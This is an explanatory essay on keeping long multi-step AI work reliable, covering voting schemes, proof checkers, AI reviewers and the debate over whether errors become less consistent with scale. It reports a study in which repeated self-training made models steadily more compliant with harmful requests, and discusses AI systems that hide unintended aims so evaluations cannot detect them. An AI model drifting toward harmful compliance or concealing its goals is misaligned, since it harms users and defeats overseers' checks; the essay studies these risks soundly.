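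Christiano's argument is about systems that seek correction, and there is little direct evidence on how they would behave over many generations. There is some evidence that good behaviour doesn't persist automatically. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own output. In each round, a model learned to answer as it would if its prompt also contained a harmless remark. At first, the models declined or safely answered all 20 harmful requests in the main experiment, but they became steadily more compliant with such requests. On a separate safety test, one model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 97%, while its performance on maths and instruction-following held up.

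The researchers suspect that the remark slightly changed the first few words of an answer and that each round of training built on the last. The effect grew with model size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and compliance fell in the smallest model. These figures show the effect near its worst, because the researchers reported the stage of training at which the model behaved least safely on a validation set. Preliminary tests with randomly chosen harmless requests did not produce the effect, although harmless requests selected for the purpose did.

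The experiment doesn't directly test Christiano's argument, because nothing in the training encouraged the models to notice or report the change. Its control runs fit the idea that drift can happen in either direction. When the added remark told the model not to help, repeated training left compliance about the same or lowered it.

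## How checking and repetition keep errors from building up

Christiano's plan to let two good copies of a model outvote a bad one resembles a much older result about computers. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published 1956) showed how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. This result is the best reason to doubt that long chains of steps must become unreliable, but it holds only if the parts fail rarely enough and their failures are independent.

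### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Suppose a memory cell holds a yes or a no and has a 0.5% chance of flipping at each cycle. The chance that it holds the right value is 68% after 100 cycles and about 50% after 1,000, which is no better than guessing.

Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a machine and send their answers to a component that outputs the majority. This component can also fail, with probability ε. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

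η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is below 1/6 and the machine repeats this step many times, the error rate settles at a stable level. With ε at 1%, that level is about 1.03%, however long the chain. If ε is 1/6 or more, the output gradually becomes no more reliable than a coin flip.

The threshold of 1/6 applies to the most favourable case. Von Neumann's rigorous construction works only if ε is below 0.73%, and it roughly triples the number of parts for every extra step in the chain. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 10⁷⁶ times as many parts.

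Von Neumann proposed multiplexing, in which a bundle of wires carries each signal. The signal is a yes if at least 93% of the wires are on and a no if at most 7% are. After each operation, a layer of "restoring" components pushes the wires back towards agreement. This works if each component has less than about a 1.07% chance of failing in an operation. If that chance is 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires fails in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 fails in about three in ten billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed about 14,000 wires per signal to run for eight hours between errors, which was impractical at the time.

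The restoring layer is essential. In later work on the same problem, Gács (1986) wrote that information stored during a computation decays, so the machine must actively maintain it.

Von Neumann also warned that unless something shuffles the wires between layers, the same faults can keep reinforcing one another, so that the machine in effect "remembers its mistakes". He called the assumption of a constant error rate unrealistic, because a part's failure rate may depend on its inputs and its history. Both warnings apply to language models, which can err more often after their own errors and much more often on some inputs than on others.

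### Voting on every step

Language models have an advantage over vacuum tubes because ordinary software can count their votes and almost never miscounts. Voting can therefore push the error rate far below that of a single answer. If a model is right 99% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

| Votes per step | Error per step | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
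| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | about 2,300 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | about 70,000 |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.97% | about 2 million |

Doing seven times the work therefore makes the horizon about 30,000 times as long. The table's figures are conservative because they are based on all wrong answers being identical. When wrong answers differ, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.

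The system has to vote at every step to get this benefit. If three copies each did all 1,000 steps alone and then voted on the final result, almost every copy would be wrong, so there would usually be no right answer to choose. Voting at each step also keeps most mistakes out of the next step's input, which limits self-conditioning.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested step-level voting on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In 2025, leading reasoning models working alone could usually manage only five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

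The researchers' system, MAKER, calls a model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the new position. MAKER keeps collecting answers until one is three votes ahead of every other. Three matching answers settle a move at once, while a single dissenting vote means that at least five are needed. If an answer is right with probability p and has only one wrong competitor, a required lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

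1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The model erred on roughly one move in a thousand. If a move is accepted only when it leads by three votes, the chance of accepting a wrong one is about one in a billion for each move and one in a thousand for the whole run.

MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, because the researchers estimated that more capable models would cost thousands of dollars more. Most moves needed only three votes, so the run took a little over three million answers. The lead an answer needs to win grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of answers grows in proportion to s ln s. At the same error rate, a task a thousand times as long would need a lead of four votes instead of three.

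Small steps make this affordable. Long answers rarely match exactly, so the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. For a model with 99% accuracy per move, the whole task would cost more than 10,000 times as much with 1,000 moves per call as with one.

MAKER also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers above about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. Discarding them barely changed the average accuracy, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which had been higher than independent errors would produce. One move still took 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper prints for that move, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

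The result shows that a chain of a million model outputs can be free of errors. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work, because every move in this puzzle has one right answer and the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. In a preliminary test on multiplication, the models also voted on how to divide the problem. The system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Nobody knows whether or how a market analysis or a research project could be divided into steps that small.

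### When every vote makes the same mistake

Voting doesn't remove correlated errors. Suppose a tenth of the 99% model's errors fall on steps where every copy gives the same wrong answer. With three votes, the chance of completing 1,000 steps drops from 74% to 29%, and no number of votes can raise it above 37%.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in another simple puzzle, Checkers Jumping. In it, n red and n blue checkers sit in a row with one gap between them, and the two colours have to swap sides by sliding or jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 with 13 checkers of each colour. As with MAKER, the models received the strategy and made one move per call.

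There were almost no errors on most moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few "hard steps." On those steps, it usually chose the right move, then miscounted a long row of identical checkers when it wrote out the new position.

Adding votes makes the result worse on steps where the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. Average accuracy hides this problem, because a model that is perfect on 194 moves and right 40% of the time on one other move still averages 99.7%.

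Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, has the model look ahead. It first collects several independent answers for a move, usually as many as there are checkers of each colour, and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, LEAD has the model write out sequences of eight consecutive moves, starting sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made, then uses the rest to vote on the current move, again requiring a lead of three.

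This helps because a model that fails on a position when its answer starts there may get it right when its answer starts earlier. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in the 15-checker puzzle right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | One answer per move | Voting on each move | LEAD |
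| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With ordinary voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the 14-checker puzzle, never solved the 15-checker one, and nearly always solved the 16-checker one. A constant error rate per step can't produce this pattern. Success seems to have depended on whether the puzzle contained a step that GPT-5.2 consistently got wrong.

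On the 13-checker puzzle with o4-mini, LEAD used about 7 million tokens, or about 36,000 per move, compared with 1.5 million in total for ordinary voting. LEAD also isn't always better. With a Qwen3 model and 14 checkers, it succeeded 84% of the time, while ordinary voting succeeded every time.

LEAD also looks ahead only when the first answers disagree. If a model makes the same mistake 90% of the time, there is a 17% chance that 17 answers will all contain it, and LEAD will accept the wrong move. With 70 answers, the chance is 0.06%. For this reason, Pushkin and Abbé switched to 70 answers for GPT-5.2's 17-checker puzzle. But if a model always makes the same mistake, collecting more answers will not reveal it.

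### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof checker tests each inference against fixed rules, so it rejects an invalid step even if many copies of a model make the same mistake. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a model can safely invent nonsense when it writes proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The model's error rate then affects how long the work takes and whether it succeeds, but not whether an accepted proof is valid. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten needs ten attempts per lemma on average, but a chain of 1,000 accepted lemmas is as sound as a single one.

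In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Claude wrote largely autonomously in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of code for the Lean proof assistant and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each of those theorems had carried a one-in-10,000 risk of an undetected mistake, the chance that all of them were correct would have been only about 5%.

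The checker did not keep the project organised. Early on, individual agents made progress but lost track of the larger proof and stopped coordinating, so the researchers had to change how the agents worked together.

OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day, according to 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. The conjecture, from 1991, is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. It implies the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture in every dimension, so a mistake in the proof would have undermined all three results. This kind of dependence makes recursive generalisation risky without a checker.

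Checked proofs also let people rely on a result before they understand it. Yuen had proved a weaker version of one of OpenAI's theorems in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the new proof was correct because it had a Lean version, but expected to need some time to digest it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

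### What a proof checker doesn't check

Meaning can still drift when someone translates a statement into formal language, as when the conjecture about four-dimensional spheres lost its Hausdorff condition.

However, formal proof greatly reduces the amount of text in which such drift can do harm. Suppose one of the 29,500 intermediate theorems doesn't mean what Claude intended. If the final theorem still follows, the mistake is harmless, and if it doesn't, the checker rejects the proof. People therefore need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Statements about waves or curved spaces rely on more definitions, so there are more places for a mistake.

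The checked statement can also cover less than the claims made about it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six OpenAI papers from December 2026 about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. The proof checker Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many such spaces, which the accepted theorem does not cover.

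The guarantees for the software libraries are also limited to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of a particular processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The formal statements came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. This probably reduced the risk of mistranslation, since the tests already defined failure in code. But a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, and the tax company's query for customers who hadn't logged in for 30 days could have passed a test like this.

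### Work that has no cheap checker

Most analysis and writing can't go through a proof checker, and expert review is slow. Even in mathematics, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that research-level proofs are hard to verify without experts.

The same bottleneck affects security research. Claude Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. By late May 2026, outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them, of which 1,726 were real. If the unreviewed reports had the same error rate, they included about 1,900 false alarms that nobody had identified.

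AI reviewers are much faster, but they can spoil good work as well as repair bad work. Let e be the error rate before review, d the share of wrong results that the review puts right, and f the share of right results that it makes wrong. The error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

Suppose a reviewer repairs 30% of errors (d) and spoils 10% of good results (f). It would raise a model's success rate from 60% to 66%, but lower a rate of 88% to 83%. A real checker, Jev, likewise helped a weaker model and hurt a stronger one on spreadsheet tasks. The more accurate the model, the smaller the share of good results a reviewer can spoil and still help. If steps are already 99% accurate, a reviewer that repairs 30% of errors helps only if it spoils fewer than one good result in 330.

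AI reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. Of the rewritten complaints that either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.2 flagged for changed facts, both flagged only about 14%. So at least one of them must have missed many real changes or raised many false alarms.

Theory is less reassuring here than it is for voting. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) shows how errors can shrink to almost nothing when agents check one another's claims, and gives MAKER as an example of the same structure. But it assumes the checks are sound, meaning an agent never confirms a false claim, though it may fail to confirm a true one. The paper excludes general debate between models because their messages can be "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong".

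Using different models could help if they make different mistakes. In the 13-checker puzzle, Pushkin and Abbé found that which steps were hard varied much more between models than between repeated samples from one model. A mixed group might outvote a mistake that one of its members always makes, although Pushkin and Abbé did not test this. Their evidence comes from models miscounting rows of checkers. For example, o4-mini tended to drop a red checker where GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Models may be more likely to share a plausible assumption, such as treating customers who haven't logged in recently as lost, than to miscount in the same way.

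Even a small overlap between models' errors would matter in a long chain. Suppose three models each always get a particular 1% of steps wrong. If no two of them fail on the same step, a majority vote is always right. If all three make the same mistake on a fifth of those steps, and their other errors don't overlap, the vote is wrong on 0.2% of steps, and a run of 1,000 steps succeeds only about 14% of the time.

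## Whether larger models and longer reasoning make errors less consistent

A vote can't correct a mistake that most attempts share, so it matters whether such mistakes make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models get larger and reason for longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this for several reasoning models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

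### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians split the average squared error of a set of predictions into two parts, bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how widely the predictions scatter around their average.

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if every run makes the same mistake, and 1 if the runs are right on average, so all the error comes from differences between runs.

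Suppose a model answers one question many times and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it is right in 60% of runs, its average score is 0.6. That is 0.4 short of a perfect score, so bias² is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

| Runs that are right | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
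| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single pass-or-fail question, error-incoherence equals the success rate. A model that is right 90% of the time therefore has higher error-incoherence than one that is right 60% of the time, even though it makes a quarter as many mistakes. Across many such questions, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a success if the model tried again.

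Multiple-choice questions require a more general formula, and the result can depend heavily on which one researchers choose. For their main results, Hägele and colleagues use a logarithmic measure of error, which severely penalises confident wrong answers. If a model's runs are spread evenly over four options, squared error gives an error-incoherence of 0.5, while the logarithmic measure gives about 0.93 when zero probabilities are replaced with the tiny value used in the paper. The paper reports similar trends with both measures.

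*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found a more serious problem with the logarithmic measure when each run gives a single answer. If the most common answer is right, nearly all the error on that question counts as variance. Error-incoherence is then about 1 whether the model is wrong in 1 run out of 30 or in 14, so it barely reflects how often the model's answer changes. This makes some sense for anyone who plans to use the most common answer across runs, since that answer would be right in both cases. The main results for the closed models avoid this problem because those models gave a probability for each option.

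### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The models answered science questions from GPQA and exam questions from MMLU, and the closed models also worked as agents on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. On the multiple-choice tests, the 30 attempts used ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so some of the variance reflects sensitivity to the prompt.

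The researchers also asked models questions such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose that example because its variance was among the highest. Open-ended versions of these questions had no correct answer to measure bias against, but the answers generally varied more in meaning when the models reasoned for longer.

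On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This is the study's best-supported result. The arithmetic in the table can't explain it, because models were less accurate on the questions that took longer, and in the table lower accuracy goes with lower error-incoherence.

Difficulty could also explain why errors are less consistent when models reason longer, because models reason longer about harder questions, and harder questions may have more plausible answers. To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into two halves, one with shorter reasoning and one with longer. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent.

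This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. Some questions may have plausible short arguments for only one or two of the options, but plausible long arguments for any of them. The pattern would then come from the question and could appear with any model. Uncertainty may also make a model both reason longer and change its answer more often.

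By contrast, raising the reasoning budget, which users of these models can set, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chance to go back and correct itself. They also looked for a link between inconsistency and how often the Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" while reasoning, but the results were unclear.

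### Switching reasoning on and off

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests the effect of reasoning more cleanly by comparing the same Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off. Two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, answered each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times.

Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, one for each combination of model size and benchmark. On GPQA, it rose from 61% to 74% for the larger model. On a set of 500 maths problems with free-form answers, the smaller model produced 339 different answers with reasoning and 522 without.

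Part of this effect could have come from differences in which problems each mode got wrong, since a reasoning model gets fewer wrong and the ones it misses may be unusual. But the effect was almost as large when Althoubi used only problems that both modes had got wrong at least twice. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems to use, and the other nine all showed an effect in the same direction.

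Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%, but the remaining errors were more alike.

This doesn't contradict the results of Hägele and colleagues. If a model is right nine times out of ten and its wrong answers are all the same, its error-incoherence is still 0.9. The two studies also make different comparisons. A model's answers can be more consistent with reasoning than without it, yet less consistent on the attempts where it reasons for unusually long. A third experiment, by Ghosal and colleagues in 2025, is consistent with this. As Althoubi describes it, forcing a reasoning model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate.

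### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes within each group. As models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the questions with the shortest reasoning but rose somewhat on those with the longest, because variance shrank more slowly than bias. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest group. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

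The rise in error-incoherence on hard questions may partly reflect progress, because a model that starts to get a question right counts as less consistent on the simple pass-or-fail measure. A small model that is right 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.1 on this measure, and a larger one that is right 60% of the time has 0.6.

Easy questions are harder to explain this way, because larger models are also more accurate on them, yet their errors became more consistent. Perhaps random errors disappear before systematic ones as models improve. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because the calculation assumes there are none. Where the key is wrong, a good model would give the correct answer every time, and the measure would count this as pure bias.

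*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found something similar on science and trivia questions. It tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and called an error self-consistent if the model's default answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. The models date from 2024 and had no reasoning training, and the sampling used fairly low randomness, which makes agreement more likely.

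Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. Each model learned from examples of correct steps, then took 2,048 steps of its own, each starting where the last ended. Error-incoherence rose as the steps went on. Larger models followed the correct path for longer, and increasing model size reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

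However, the variance in this experiment comes from using 4,096 different starting points, not from repeating runs. The models always chose their most likely output, so a second run from the same starting point would have ended in the same place. A model could therefore make a perfectly repeatable error from each starting point and still score high for incoherence. The experiment is reasonable evidence that long chains of small steps are hard to keep on course, but it doesn't show that repeating a run would expose the error.

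The paper's remaining evidence on size is a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, published in 2023. Four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal could explain their behaviour. The raters did not know the hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence, and this held separately for living things, AI models and organisations.

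These rankings measure opinions about coherence, which is a different property from the consistency of errors. A large company may look less coherent than a thermostat because it runs many largely unrelated projects, but that is little evidence of whether it would make the same mistake twice.

### The dispute over what the study shows

The paper and its blog post drew strong criticism on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM argued that the word "incoherence" is misleading because it suggests confused or self-defeating behaviour. By the paper's definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly incoherent even though it would hardly ever fail, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would be perfectly coherent.

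A member of the research team agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also listed two other kinds of coherence that the study did not measure: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run are related. The second is closer to error amplification and self-conditioning. A run could contain one early mistake and 50 steps that faithfully build on it, and the study would measure only whether the final result matched those of other runs.

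Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that even the narrower measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Variation is also sometimes desirable. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and a writer who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones. The study avoids such cases by using tasks with fixed targets, which also limits what we can conclude from it about open-ended work.

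The critics and the researchers also disagreed about model size. RobertM pointed out that for Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the small trained models and the survey showed a clear increase, and only the language models gave mixed results. But the language models are the most relevant of the three kinds of evidence, and the other two do not measure variation between repeated runs. The researchers' own revised post fairly concludes that the relationship is inconsistent.

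The largest disagreement is about superintelligent AI. The researchers argued that if errors on long tasks are mostly inconsistent, future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. The argument has some merit, because a system that plans very well but has the wrong goal should err in the same direction each time. Scattered errors are therefore some evidence that we have not built such a system.

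RobertM replied that experiments on current models can't support conclusions about superintelligence, and that the paper largely ignores AI systems that would hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein countered that such a system would fit the framework, because it would consistently cause an outcome people did not want. He also argued that measured trends often extend from tiny models to large ones, and said he trusts them more than thought experiments.

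Sohl-Dickstein's point about hidden aims is correct only once the system acts on them. A system that behaves well in every test produces no errors to split into bias and variance, so the measure can't detect the hidden aims. His argument about trends also depends on a reliable trend, which the study found for reasoning length but not for model size.

The paper also argues from theory that among all possible dynamical systems (systems whose state changes step by step according to a rule), those that optimise a fixed goal are extremely rare. The critics replied that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet developers have built them. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and said it supported the argument, because nearly every useful property takes hard work to train. He thinks AI companies are working to reduce their models' total error, and that this work doesn't determine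 whether the remaining error will be bias or variance.

The researchers changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in *The Hot Mess of AI*, but the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still uses the old term. They also revised the post to present the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures, removed a claim about "supercoherence", and added a paragraph on the limits of the method. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the original post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper. The revised paper still predicts that more capable systems doing harder tasks will fail in less consistent ways.

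### Evidence from newer models and agents

Studies from 2026 do not show that failures on long tasks are generally inconsistent. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a coding agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each, taking about 61 steps per run. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and failed every time on 28, which account for nearly 60% of failed runs. If each run is scored only as a pass or a fail, error-incoherence is at most about 0.23.

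*AgentLens* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for GLM-5.1, which attempted 32 software scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The mixed scenarios therefore produced at least 16 failures, compared with 5 from the scenario it always failed. The researchers chose a mid-range model because they expected its results to vary, so an agent's error-incoherence seems to depend heavily on how many tasks are near the limit of its ability.

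Pass-or-fail results also can't show whether repeated failures have the same cause. An agent could fail a task eight times with eight different bugs, and the failures would still count as a consistent error. Hägele and colleagues' SWE-bench results have the same limitation, because they recorded only which software tests passed in each run.

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) compared the wrong answers that models gave on repeated runs. Six models that can read images, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, followed paths through 300 pictures and answered with sequences of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave exactly the same sequence 42% to 74% of the time. Independent errors would almost never match this often, because there are so many possible sequences. The tasks were fairly short and visual, so the results are little evidence about month-long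 projects, but they show that newer models can still make highly repeatable mistakes.

### Why consistent errors are more fragile

Inconsistent errors are easier to find and remove when the work can be repeated. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times and averaged its probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the model in the table that is right 60% of the time, averaging eight runs would reduce variance from 0.24 to 0.03 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.16.

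Error-incoherence can differ from the share of error that repetition can fix. Averaging would leave that model with a bias² of 0.16, but a vote over enough runs would give the right answer nearly every time. If the model were right only 40% of the time and always made the same mistake otherwise, its error-incoherence would be 0.4, but voting would make the result worse, as it did on the hard steps in Checkers Jumping.

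Repetition is also impractical when an agent's actions can't be reversed, as Hägele and colleagues point out.

In the tax example, suppose half of the runs use the 30-day rule and the other half use the company's definition. Two runs would disagree half the time, so a reviewer would have reason to check the definition. If every run uses the 30-day rule, they all recommend reversing the price increase, and their agreement makes the recommendation look more reliable. High error-incoherence would make long work less predictable but its errors easier to detect, because repeating the work would reveal that something was wrong.

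Tests of error detection support this. One common method is to ask a model the same question several times and treat variation in the meaning of its answers as a warning sign. Tan and colleagues tested this method with Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. When the errors were inconsistent, wrong answers scored as more suspicious than right ones 88% of the time. When the errors were self-consistent, this fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

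A small network that read the model's internal state did better, at 73%, and adding a second model's internal state raised this to 83%. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B's errors were self-consistent. These tests covered only trivia and school science.

Reducing variance can make a result more fragile. *from drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon* notes that a looser prompt can let a model fall back on a generic response, which is more stable from run to run but may be systematically wrong. Training can have the same effect. Hägele and colleagues distinguish between bias that arises when a model misses its training objective and bias in the objective itself. They expect the second kind to dominate if developers train very capable models on badly chosen objectives. If developers rewarded a model for analyses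 that used the 30-day rule, better training would make it apply the rule more consistently.

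## How coherence over long work is measured

A good measure of coherence should detect faults that single-step accuracy misses, such as the wrong customer list in the churn analysis. It should work without an answer key, since people often want help with questions that nobody has answered yet. It should also predict from short tests how a system will do on longer work, which costs more to run and takes longer to grade.

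### Checking answers that nobody can grade

A person who can't tell whether either of two answers is right may still see that they can't both be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds a testing method on this idea. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives the team a 50% chance of winning is inconsistent if it gives it less than a 50% chance of getting through.

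Each check has a condition P on the questions and a condition Q that the correct answers must satisfy whenever P holds. A model f passes if

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

In the football example, P is that the first event can't happen without the second, and Q is that the first probability is no higher than the second. A single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

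The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any person, so people can't reliably grade its judgement of a position, but they can check whether it is consistent. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning, so Leela's score should stay the same. Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a test of 200,000 such positions, the score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting Leela search eight times as much made these failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer. Deliberately looking for positions that cause failures found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did, so a random test can make a system look more consistent than it is.

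GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now old, often contradicted themselves when forecasting. Fluri and colleagues counted an inconsistency as strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 was strongly inconsistent on 11% of questions paired with their opposites, and on 59% of the sets that tested Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. Telling GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite cut the 11% to 3%, but didn't improve its results on the other checks.

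GPT-3.5 also made contradictory bail decisions. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it denied bail on the real criminal record but changed its decision when the researchers made the record worse.

### Turning a contradiction into a profit

Some contradictions are worse than others, so comparing results from different checks requires a common scale of severity. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a contradiction by how much money someone could make by betting against the contradictory forecasts.

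Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its negation. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1. If the model had to trade at prices equal to its probabilities, someone could charge it 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

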